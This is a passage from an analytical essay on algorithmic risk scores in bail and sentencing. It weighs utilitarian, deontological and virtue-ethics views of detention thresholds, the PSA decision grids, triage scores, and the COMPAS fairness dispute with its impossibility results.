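A prediction of what a defendant will do if released also doesn't show whether a stricter decision would help. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides defendants into four groups: those who would avoid rearrest with or without cash bail, those who would be rearrested only without it, those who would be rearrested only with it, and those who would be rearrested either way. A conventional risk score gives the second and fourth groups the same high number, although cash bail would prevent rearrest only in the second. *Triage Score* proposes scores that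 account for what would happen both with and without cash bail. Since nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, such scores need strong assumptions too. The assumptions are more plausible in the Utah trial the researchers analyze, because judges there based their decisions on paper files that the researchers could also read.

### The 2018 bail study

The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which used New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. This let the researchers avoid part of the selective labels problem. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, because the outcomes of those cases were known. The algorithm then picked the riskiest of these defendants to jail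 until the total share jailed matched that of a stricter judge, and the researchers compared its results with that judge's.

The algorithm did better, and in a broader simulation it cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could do this while reducing racial disparities. These large gains gave utilitarians a strong reason to take risk scores seriously.

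There are good reasons to be cautious about the numbers. "Crime" in the headline figures meant failing to appear in court, although the researchers found reductions in other categories too. The simulation also had to fill in outcomes for people whom judges had jailed, and the Pennsylvania results suggest that the method used can matter a lot. Finally, the simulation assumed that the algorithm's decisions would be followed, whereas real judges can ignore them. Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw the PSA in roughly half of cases, chosen effectively at random. In preliminary data on 1,891 cases, it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. This shows that a court can't assume it will get the simulated gains, though it doesn't refute the 2018 study, because the PSA is much simpler than the New York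 algorithm.

### Why desert cannot be a target

A prediction target must be something people can later observe. Incapacitation suits prediction well because it depends on what an offender would do if free. For rehabilitation, the system should instead predict how much a program would lower the offender's chance of reoffending. Drug treatment may help a moderate-risk offender a lot but a high-risk offender not at all. A sentence's deterrent effect on other people is even harder to predict, because they are strangers who may never hear of the sentence.

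The punishment an offender deserves depends on the past crime, so no later event can show that four years was the right sentence and five was too many. A model trained on past sentences would predict what judges usually impose. If judges had punished poor burglars more harshly than rich fraudsters for equally serious crimes, the model would reproduce that difference and still be rated accurate. Such a model could help a judge notice that a sentence is unusual, but it could not show whether the sentence is deserved.

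### Which facts may count against a person

Deontologists object to some inputs even when those inputs improve predictions. The 21-year-old woman has the highest new-arrest score of the three defendants. All five of her points come from her age, which she did not choose, and an unproven charge, of which she may be innocent.

One version of the objection rejects all use of group statistics against an individual. Pollanen cites the legal scholar Sonja Starr, who questions whether such statistics can justify an individual's punishment. This version would exclude even past convictions, which reflect the defendant's own conduct but add points only because police often rearrested other people with convictions. It would also rule out a judge's worry about releasing a man because he skipped court, since the judge is generalizing from other people too, just less precisely. A narrower version excludes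 traits that people don't choose, such as race, sex and age, and allows past conduct. It is easier to defend, although heavy policing can give someone a longer record than a person elsewhere who behaved the same way.

Utilitarians reply that leaving out useful facts causes mistakes, which sometimes harm the people the rule was meant to protect. Suppose police rearrest 30% of men with a certain record and 20% of women with the same record. If the groups are of equal size, a score that ignores sex gives everyone 25%, which overstates the women's risk of rearrest. California's parole risk score uses gender, according to a regulation quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025). Leaving out a trait also may not remove its influence, because other inputs can stand in for it. Steging and Zbiegień kept race and sex in their models partly for this reason.

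An input can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show when this happens, using geography as an example. If two men have identical records but one lives in a heavily policed area and the other in a lightly policed one, the first has probably committed fewer crimes, because police in his area catch a larger share of offenders. Yet he is more likely to be rearrested, for the same reason. Adding his address to the model would therefore raise his score when it should lower it.

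Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a similar argument about adjusting models for racial fairness. Critics say this reduces accuracy, but they usually measure accuracy against arrests. In the COMPAS data, recorded reoffending was 12 to 19 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for otherwise similar white ones. If biased policing produced that gap, correcting for it may make the score better at predicting actual reoffending. The researchers think it probably did, partly because another study found a gap of similar size in pretrial detention, but they accept that this is not proof. The argument is strongest for drug offenses and weaker for assault and robbery, where Fogliato and colleagues found higher arrest rates for white offenders.

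The rejoinder supports the PSA's decision to leave out geography. It has much less bearing on whether the score should use age, unless police are also quicker to arrest young people for the same conduct. A jurisdiction could at least measure the effect of excluding age by refitting the score without it and estimating how many more people it would have to jail to prevent the same number of arrests. Even many utilitarians might accept the change for the sake of public trust if it meant jailing two more people per thousand defendants, but if it meant jailing 80 more, a deontologist would have to justify to those 80 people why they should go to jail so that the score could ignore age.

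## Weighing wrongful detention against wrongful release

Once a system produces a probability, someone has to decide how high it must be before the court jails a person. Jailing everyone who has the same 30% risk as the burglary defendant would mean about seven needless detentions for every three rearrests prevented. Choosing a threshold therefore means accepting some number of needless detentions for each rearrest prevented, whether or not the people choosing it think of it that way.

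### Two threshold rules

One way to find the right threshold is to compare the harm of detention, D, with the harm of the crime, C. If detention lowers the chance of the crime by p, it prevents p × C of harm on average, so it prevents more harm than it inflicts only when p is greater than D/C. If four months in jail is a quarter as bad as the crime, detention has to lower the chance of the crime by more than 25 percentage points.

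In this rule, p counts only the crime that detention would prevent beyond what milder measures could, so it can be lower than the risk score. If text reminders and a GPS tracker would cut the defendant's risk from 30% to 18%, detention can prevent only the remaining 18 points. p also includes detention's effect on crime after the case ends. *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release* (Severson, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) cites findings by Goldin and Yang (2018) that release raised the chance of rearrest before the end of the case by 13.4 percentage points but lowered it afterwards by 15.0. Those figures are for borderline defendants, whom some judges would release and others would jail. For them, p is roughly zero over the whole period, so detention would not be worthwhile even if it did very little harm.

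The other rule compares the expected harm from each kind of error. Suppose a wrongful detention is k times as bad as a wrongful release, and the chance that the defendant would commit a crime if released is q. The expected harm is k × (1 − q) if the court detains him and q if it releases him. The court should therefore detain him only if q is above k/(1 + k).

| How bad is a wrongful detention? | k | Detain only above |
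|---|---|---|
| Ten times as bad as a wrongful release | 10 | 10/11, or about 91% |
| Equally bad | 1 | 50% |
| A tenth as bad | 1/10 | 1/11, or about 9% |

The rule can also be used to calculate k from a threshold. A threshold of 30% implies a k of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A designer who picks 30% has in effect decided that jailing a harmless man for four months is less than half as bad as releasing a man whom police then rearrest.

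The two rules can give different thresholds. If D is 1 and C is 4, the first rule gives 25%. A designer who sets k at 1/4 because jail is a quarter as bad as the crime gets 20% from the second. They differ because the first rule counts the harm of jailing a man who would have offended, and the second doesn't. To make them agree, the designer has to subtract that harm from the harm of a wrongful release, which raises k to 1/3 and the second threshold to 25%. Leaving it out assumes that the man's suffering doesn't matter, although no court has convicted him of the crime he is charged with and he hasn't committed the predicted one.

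Lawyers sometimes cite the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Using his ratio for k would give the 91% threshold. But Blackstone was writing about conviction, which is a finding about what someone did. In the bail calculation, a wrongful detention means jailing someone who would have behaved well if released, even if he is guilty of the burglary.

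The harms also differ. Detention before trial usually lasts months rather than years and leaves no conviction, which might justify a lower k. But the state has proved less against the defendant, and jail may hurt his defense. Severson and colleagues cite St. Louis's 2024 review of 57 studies, which found that detained defendants were more likely to plead guilty and to be sentenced to incarceration. Some of that gap may exist because judges detain people with weaker cases. A court that wants to use ten to one for bail has to argue for that ratio separately.

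### Asking people how bad jail is

The first rule needs a value for D/C, and the best-known attempt to measure it is Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*. They start from *United States v. Salerno* (1987), in which the Supreme Court allowed detention before trial when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty. They read this as a cost-benefit test. Because the Court also held that such detention is not punishment, they argue that judges may not discount the detainee's suffering as deserved.

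Stevenson described their online survey on UVA Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between the two, such as a month in jail or a burglary. If they chose jail, the next question offered a longer stay. At the end, they said how much jail time would be exactly as bad as the crime. The researchers asked people to imagine both harms happening to themselves because they expected respondents to care less about a stranger in jail.

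The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as a serious assault. *Choosing Freedom*, a later summary in Inquest by the researchers and two colleagues, gives one day for both burglary and robbery.

On these figures, jailing someone for a month is justified only if it prevents at least 30 burglaries, ten robberies or one serious assault. The burglary defendant faces four months, so jailing him would do as much harm as about 120 burglaries. A court following this rule would release him even if he were certain to break into another shop. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson suggest that detention might be justified, for example, for a defendant with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault within two weeks, if the court holds him for only those two weeks.

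No current tool can identify such people. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which 2.5% of the highest-risk group had a violent rearrest within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offense, and the detention would do about 40 times as much harm as it prevented. Rearrests undercount crime, but even if police made an arrest for only one violent offense in four, the ratio would be about ten to one.

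### How far to trust the survey

Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention* (Carter, 2021) reproduces the spread of answers, and we can use it to work out what different respondents' values would imply for a four-month detention. The last column assumes that jail would remove all of the risk and that eight months is twice as bad as four.

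| Respondent | Jail time as bad as a serious assault | Chance of an assault needed to justify four months |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 5 days | Even certainty is not enough |
| Median | 1 month | Even certainty is not enough |
| 75th percentile | 6 months | 67% |
| 90th percentile | 3.5 years | About 10% |

The median is a reasonable way to stop extreme answers from dominating, but it isn't obvious that a utilitarian should use it. Utilitarians count how strongly people feel, and a tenth of respondents would spend at least 3.5 years in jail to avoid an assault. Stevenson and Mayson's conclusion is therefore firmer for burglary than for assault, since even the 90th percentile for burglary was two months.

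People may also be bad at imagining jail. Stevenson and Mayson's survey partly addresses this concern, because nearly a third of the sample said that they or a loved one had been in jail, and those respondents gave almost the same median answers as everyone else. But that group combines people who had been in jail with people who only had a loved one there. Bambauer and Roth (2021) used the same method to study prison sentences and found that women were more willing than men to suffer an attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference by gender.

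The survey covered burglary, robbery and nonsexual assault, so it didn't measure how people weigh murder or rape against detention. A small chance of a terrible crime can outweigh a large chance of a minor one. If someone would rather spend 40 years in jail than be murdered, a month's detention would be worthwhile by that standard if it lowered the chance of a murder by just over 0.2 percentage points. Probably no tool can identify defendants who pose that much risk, since murder is much rarer than the violent arrests that tools already predict poorly, but a judge who worries about murder isn't simply miscalculating.

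The survey also covers only the harm to the victim and the detainee. Crime frightens neighbors, and jail deprives families of a parent and an income. Severson and colleagues cite an estimate by Dobbie and Yang (2021) that detainees lose $30,000 on average in earnings and benefits. Stevenson and Mayson expect that including these indirect harms would not change their main result, which is plausible but unproven.

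The defendant may have had to serve some of the jail time anyway, because American courts subtract pretrial detention from a later sentence. If the court convicts the burglary defendant and gives him six months, his four months in jail before trial harm him less than the survey implies. But Ferzan points out in *The Trouble with Time Served* that people who are acquitted or have their charges dismissed get nothing in return for their time in jail, and they are the people a court should most want to protect.

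Stevenson and Mayson find it hardest to dismiss the objection that a defendant may be partly to blame for the danger he poses, so his suffering should count for less than a victim's. They agree that this seems right in some cases, such as when there is credible evidence that he threatened a particular person. As a general policy, though, it treats people as guilty before trial. They suspect that courts already give defendants' suffering less weight without saying so, which would help explain why American jails hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on any given day.

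### How local frameworks turn scores into advice

With the PSA, most of the weighing happens in the decision framework that each jurisdiction writes to turn the three results into advice.

The usual tool is a grid, with the failure-to-appear score along one side and the new-arrest score along the other. In a grid from the City of New Orleans, each cell gives a risk level from 1 to 5, and a violence flag raises the level by one. The level then determines the advice on release and supervision. The three invented defendants from the comparison of PSA scores would fare as follows:

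| Defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | Level from grid | Violence flag | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 22, burglary | 4 | 3 | 3 | No | 3 |
| Man of 45, assault | 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes | 3 |
| Woman of 21, shoplifting | 2 | 4 | 3 | No | 3 |

All three get the same advice, although the court has quite different reasons to worry about them. The two men have the same new-arrest score, so in their case the grid gives two extra points for missing court the same weight as a warning of violence. Someone in New Orleans had to choose that weighting, or a similar one, because every grid requires one.

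Frameworks can also override the scores. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), staff check for certain charges before they look at the grid, and some of those charges lead directly to a recommendation against release. Other serious charges make the recommendation one step more restrictive, for instance changing it from release without supervision to release with monitoring. Legislators can change these rules quickly. According to a New Jersey Courts directive (2022), a law signed on June 30 of that year took effect immediately and required staff to recommend against release for people facing specified gun charges. The law changed the recommendation for these defendants even though they had not become more likely to commit a crime.

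A utilitarian could defend stricter advice for serious charges if people facing them tend to commit worse crimes when released, since worse crimes raise C and so lower the threshold for detention. If they don't, stricter advice means detaining people for what they may already have done, which looks a lot like punishment before trial.

The PSA's advisers have moved away from this approach. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Best Practices in Pretrial Moving to a Release Conditions Matrix* (2021) tells courts to drop increases based on the charge and never to include detention or money bail in a grid. It also warns against coloring cells orange or red, and says the grid should only match people with conditions of release, such as reminders and check-ins. By contrast, a sample grid from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance includes a presumption of detention, but only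 for violent felony charges.

Leaving detention out of the grid prevents a score from sending anyone to jail automatically. The judge still has to apply a threshold when she decides who is too dangerous to release. That threshold depends on how many wrongful detentions she would accept to prevent one wrongful release, and nobody can inspect that judgment when it is only in her head.

### Triage scores

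The first threshold rule depends on how much a stricter decision would lower the risk. Imai and colleagues proposed "triage scores" in June 2026 to measure this reduction. They call their four types of defendant safe, preventable, backlash and hopeless.

Suppose a crime does harm of 1 and demanding cash bail does harm of 0.2. The table shows what cash bail gains or loses for each type, compared with release. The fourth column ignores any crime that a defendant commits after the court demands cash bail, as a conventional risk score in effect does, while the last column counts it.

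| Type | Rearrest if released? | Rearrest with cash bail? | Gain, ignoring crime after bail | Gain, counting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | +0.8 | −0.2 |

Now take 100 defendants who each have a 30% risk of committing a crime if released, of whom 65 are safe, 15 preventable, five backlash and 15 hopeless. Demanding cash bail from all of them produces a gain of 10 if crime after bail is ignored, but a loss of 10 if it is counted. With cash bail, 20 of the 100 would still commit a crime, so p in the first threshold rule is only 10 percentage points, below the D/C of 20%.

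As long as the harms simply add up, as they do here, a court can evaluate a policy without knowing each defendant's type. It needs only estimates of the average rearrest rates with and without cash bail for people with similar records.

Imai and colleagues also allow for what they call regret, an extra penalty that depends on what would have happened under the other decision. A court could use it to treat demanding cash from a safe defendant as worse than demanding it from a preventable one, even though neither commits a crime afterwards.

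They applied these ideas to a trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. For each defendant, the researchers randomly decided whether the judge would see the PSA. The PSA and its local framework recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges granted it in 18.3% of cases without the PSA and 23.6% with it, so the advice made them somewhat more lenient. In the Wisconsin trial, the PSA had little overall effect.

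Stevenson said on UVA Law's podcast that one possible reason for the judges' strictness is that a judge can, in extreme cases, lose her job if someone she releases then commits a serious crime.

Imai and colleagues show that whether it was better for the Utah judges to see the PSA depends on the values used in the calculation. They varied the harm assigned to cash bail, the harm assigned to a crime committed after cash bail, and the size of the regret penalty.

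- The worse they assumed cash bail to be, the more often decisions made with the PSA came out ahead, because judges who saw it demanded cash less often.
- Adding a small regret penalty generally favored the PSA too, since it penalized needless strictness. The effect faded as the penalty grew, because their formula also increased the penalty for releasing someone whom cash bail would have stopped.
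- They also had software search for the best simple rule for deciding who should pay. With a small regret penalty, counting missed hearings after cash bail as more harmful led to a rule that demanded cash from substantially fewer people.

The researchers chose these values for illustration and have not built a triage score that a court could use. They leave decision-makers to supply their own values. That is the right division of labor, but it means that a court can't learn whether the PSA improves its decisions, even from a large randomized trial, without first stating how bad it thinks cash bail is.

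### Why a higher price is not a prohibition

A regret penalty may seem to build a right to liberty into the calculation. Suppose again that a crime does harm of 1, and that jail does harm of 0.2 and prevents the crime completely. If jailing someone who would not have committed the crime adds a penalty of r, the threshold for detention is (0.2 + r)/(1 + r).

| Extra penalty, r | Detain only above |
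|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 93% |

A larger penalty protects many more people, but the threshold never reaches 100%, so the calculation always recommends jail if the predicted risk is high enough. Imai and colleagues note that with only two possible decisions and two outcomes, a court could get the same results by weighing ordinary harms, without any regret. In this case, regret has the same effect as treating detention as more harmful. For example, someone who feels no regret but thinks jail does harm of 0.6 would also use a threshold of 60%.

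Deontologists object to weighing wrongful detention against wrongful release at all. *Taming Dangerousness* (Baughman, 2024) argues that the debate about bail, by focusing on how dangerous defendants are, has neglected their right to liberty before trial and come to treat detention as the default. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that many thoughtful people, asked how many defendants the state should jail to prevent one crime, would answer "none". They set that answer aside because American law already permits such detention, as it permits quarantine. This is fair in a paper about what current law implies, but it doesn't show that "none" is wrong.

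The penalty also covers only part of the objection, because it applies only when the court jails someone who would not have committed a crime. A deontologist thinks the court also wrongs the defendants who would have, because it jails them for crimes they haven't committed and might still decide not to commit. If predictions were perfect, the court would never jail a harmless person by mistake and the penalty would never apply, but the deontologist would still object.

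Utilitarians can reasonably reply that if the burglary defendant were almost certain to kill someone, refusing to detain him would sacrifice a stranger to protect the defendant's rights. But even deontologists who would detain a man for making threats can't accept detaining someone because the predicted benefit outweighs the harm to him, however heavily that harm is weighted. To follow their view, a designer has to rule out some grounds for detention before the system adds up any harms.

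## Setting limits that good outcomes cannot override

To build a side constraint into software, a designer removes options before the system compares their results. If a county bars detention for nonviolent charges, its program should never work out whether jailing the burglary defendant would be worth it. The limit can take four forms:

- A forbidden input is a fact that the system never receives. The PSA's developers left out race, for example.
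- A forbidden output is advice that the system cannot give. A release grid with no cell for detention cannot recommend jail, however high the score.
- A cap limits how much the system may recommend, such as 30 days in custody on a misdemeanor charge.
- A condition on the optimizer, the software that searches for the best model, limits which models it may choose. It might accept only models whose false positive rates for Black and white defendants differ by no more than five percentage points.

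A defendant can check whether the system used a forbidden input, produced a forbidden output or exceeded a cap in her own case. But no single case can show whether it meets a condition on error rates, because those rates are averages over many people.

### Constraints and penalties

Designers often turn a requirement into a penalty instead. The software lowers each model's score for every point of unfairness and picks the model with the highest result. Suppose a county wants to keep the gap in false positive rates to five points or less, and it has three models to choose from.

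| Model | Crimes prevented | Gap in false positive rates | Total with a penalty of 0.5 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 points | 90 |
| B | 96 | 5 points | 93.5 |
| C | 80 | 0 points | 80 |

A constraint of five points and a penalty of 0.5 both select model B. If better data lets model A prevent 110 crimes, its total rises to 100 and the penalty method switches to A, even though A's gap is four times what the county wanted and nobody decided to relax the rule. The constraint still selects B.

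Sometimes no penalty ranks the right model first. If model B prevented only 84 crimes, any penalty below about 1.07 per point would rank it below A, and any penalty above 0.8 would rank it below C. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that this can happen in the kind of optimization used in deep learning. They also argue that penalties weaken accountability. Anyone can check whether a model meets a limit of five points, and raising the limit to eight is visible, but lowering a penalty from 0.5 to 0.3 looks like routine tuning.

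They recommend methods that target the limit directly. One such method automatically raises the penalty while the model breaks the limit and lowers it when the model is comfortably within the limit. But, as they acknowledge, a model that meets a limit on past data may break it on new defendants, so a court has to keep checking the model.

Several constraints together can also rule out every model, whereas with penalties some model always has the highest total. The best-known dispute about fairness in criminal justice turned out to involve limits that no realistic system could meet at the same time.

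### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS, the risk score at issue in *State v. Loomis*, and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial and used names and birth dates to find their later criminal records. They counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

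| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS erred in opposite directions for Black and white defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk, while among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely not to have been flagged.

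Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a flag was about equally likely to be correct for Black and white defendants, a property researchers call predictive parity. The last row shows this. The scores were also roughly calibrated for each race. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found that among defendants who scored 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants were arrested again.

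Both sides had their arithmetic right. ProPublica found that 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest had been flagged. Northpointe found that 1,369 of the 2,174 flagged Black defendants had a new arrest. A judge looking at a flag needs Northpointe's figure, because she doesn't know what the defendant will do. ProPublica replied that things look very different to defendants, particularly those the test wrongly classifies as future criminals.

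Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many people with new arrests in its data, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The correction has more effect on the figures that Northpointe relied on.

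A gap in error rates between groups can lead to a large difference in jail time. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers a policy that gives everyone flagged as high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If Broward County jailed flagged defendants for four months and released the rest, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 1.8 months in jail, compared with 0.9 months for their white counterparts.

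### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe could not have fixed the gap while keeping predictive parity. Her result depends on the base rate, p, which is the share of a group who have a new arrest. PPV is the share of flagged people who have one, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. They always satisfy this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

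Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 50% of the first and 30% of the second will have a new arrest. In both groups, 60% of the score's flags are right, and the score misses 35% of the people who will have a new arrest.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (65% of them) | 325 | 195 |
| Wrong flags (two for every three correct ones) | 217 | 130 |
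| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

If a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of future arrests in each, the group with the higher rate of new arrests will have a higher false positive rate. A larger share of its members are flagged correctly, so a larger share are also flagged wrongly, while a smaller share have no new arrest. To equalize the false positive rates, a designer would have to let a flag indicate a different likelihood of arrest in each group or miss a larger share of future arrests in one of them.

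The base rates in Broward were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%, according to the equation. So the difference in base rates explains most of the gap between the false positive rates of 45% and 23%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores rather than flags. They considered three conditions:

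1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, because a calibrated score's average in each group must equal that group's base rate. Suppose people who go on to reoffend have an average score of 60% in both groups. In a group with a base rate of 50%, everyone else must average 40% to bring the overall average down to 50%. In a group with a base rate of 30%, everyone else must average about 17%.

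Approximate fairness has the same problem, because a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem applies to any way of assigning probabilities, including a human judge's. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. One way to meet them is then to give everybody the same score, which doesn't help a judge identify who is riskier.

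Some designers prefer statistical parity, which means flagging the same share of each group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that this is compatible with equal error rates only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the system flags people at random. If reoffending rates differ, a system that has equal error rates and is better than chance will flag a larger share of the group with the higher rate.

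The base rates in these calculations are arrest rates. Where police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, as the figures on drug offenses suggest, part of the conflict comes from bad measurement and would disappear with better data. Any real difference in offending would still produce the conflict.

### What fairness constraints cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues made the best-known estimate of what courts give up when they impose fairness constraints. They used data on 3,377 Black and white defendants from the Broward dataset and built a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. In every comparison, a hypothetical court detained 30% of defendants, choosing the riskiest ones the rules allowed. With one risk threshold for everyone, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. The researchers then tested rules that required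 different kinds of equality between the two groups.

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates for people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

Equal detention rates would therefore mean that, of every 100 people detained, 17 would be lower-risk people jailed instead of 17 higher-risk people, who would be released. These figures come from one county's data from more than a decade ago, and they measure violent crime by arrests of released defendants.

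Newer studies suggest that designers can often narrow the gap in error rates, though not close it, with little loss of performance. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) compares several methods on COMPAS data. One cut a measure of the gap from 0.242 to 0.154, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.4%. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines RisCanvi, a risk score used in Catalan prisons. Searching among simple scoring systems within 1% of the best result on the study's performance measure reduced the largest difference in error rates between any two subgroups to 5% on new data.

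These results are possible because many different models can predict about equally well, so a designer can choose the fairest. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, likewise propose keeping differences in false negative rates within a small tolerance instead of requiring exact equality. They minimize the remaining errors, weighted by how bad each kind is.

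Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make the stronger claim that fairness may require no trade-off, but their experiments give it little support. The table sums their results for Black defendants and everyone else, 1,244 people in total. They ran the two tests separately, so each has its own standard model.

| Model | People flagged | Flagged, no new arrest | New arrest, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, first test | 300 | 90 | 231 |
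| Equal flagging rates | 23 | 3 | 421 |
| Standard model, second test | 431 | 141 | 151 |
| Equal error rates | 219 | 39 | 261 |

The model in the first test achieved equality by flagging almost nobody. A higher threshold could have produced most of the change in both tests without any fairness constraint. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided this problem by always detaining 30% of defendants. The second test narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among defendants with no new arrest, the constrained model wrongly flagged 7.5% of Black defendants and 2.7% of others.

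Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint can overcorrect, and the first one surely did. Under it, the model missed 421 of the 441 people who had a new arrest. Bias in arrest records may excuse some of those misses, but heavier policing of Black people can't justify missing 171 of the 179 people in that group who were not Black.

### Are equal error rates a right?

A deontologist can make a good case that they are. Two people who would both stay out of trouble have done equally little to deserve jail. If one of them is nearly twice as likely to be flagged because of the group he belongs to, he seems to have a complaint, however many crimes the system prevents.

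But a right to equal error rates is odd, because a court can equalize them without helping anyone. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, the court could match the two false positive rates by wrongly flagging about 173 more people in the second group, which would not help anyone in the first.

The false positive rate can also improve while every wrongly flagged person stays flagged. Suppose police arrest another 300 people from the first group for trivial offenses, and all of them get low scores and stay out of trouble. The rate falls from 217 in 500 to 217 in 800, or from 43% to 27%. The system now looks fairer to this group even though the police have made things worse for it.

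The strongest objection is to how a court would reach equality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the method that reduces public safety the least generally uses a different threshold for each race. For example, the court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. A white defendant who scores 5 would then go to jail, while a Black defendant with the same score would go home. The white defendant could fairly say that the court was using him to correct a statistic, which is what a side constraint should prevent.

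Defenders of a single threshold say that equal treatment means holding everyone to the same standard of risk. A single threshold is a better candidate for a right, because each defendant can ask whether the court would have released someone of another race with the same risk. Utilitarians also have a reason to favor it, because it gives the best total outcome if the court counts only the violent crimes that detention prevents and a fixed amount of harm for each person detained.

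A single threshold is only as fair as the scores, though, and calibrated scores can be unfair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. In their example, 20% of defendants of each race will reoffend. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. These scores are calibrated for both races. With a threshold of 30%, the court detains the Black defendants scored at 40% and no white defendants.

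Carelessness can have similar effects. Among people COMPAS rated high risk in Broward County, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women were arrested again within two years, according to ProPublica. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it. Applying one threshold to both sexes therefore held women to a harsher standard.

A single threshold treats groups equally only if their scores mean the same thing, are based on equally good information, and predict something that police don't record more often for one group than another. A large gap in error rates is a good reason to check all three conditions, even if equal error rates are not themselves a right.

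The theories also disagree about whether the remaining gap should be a constraint or a penalty. A utilitarian would choose a penalty, because the gap matters only through its effects. Jailing many people from one neighborhood may do extra harm to its families or make residents less willing to help the police. The calculation by Corbett-Davies and colleagues leaves out these long-term effects. If the harm is large, a utilitarian may accept some extra crime to reduce the gap. A deontologist would reject that trade if it required treating two equally risky people differently because of race.

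Virtue ethicists would care less about finding the correct measure of fairness. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A fair-minded judge who knows that police patrol a defendant's street every night will give his three minor arrests less weight than they carry in the score. Honesty also requires the court to say which kind of fairness it gave up. Telling defendants only that the score "is fair" would mislead them, whichever measure the score meets.

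A duty to search for less discriminatory models makes a better absolute rule than a duty to reach equal error rates, because a designer can always carry out the search. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a proposal by Black and colleagues that would place this duty on the companies that build and use such systems. A court could refuse to buy any score whose developer had not looked for a less discriminatory model, and could require the developer to publish the gaps that remained.

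### When the law restricts the correction

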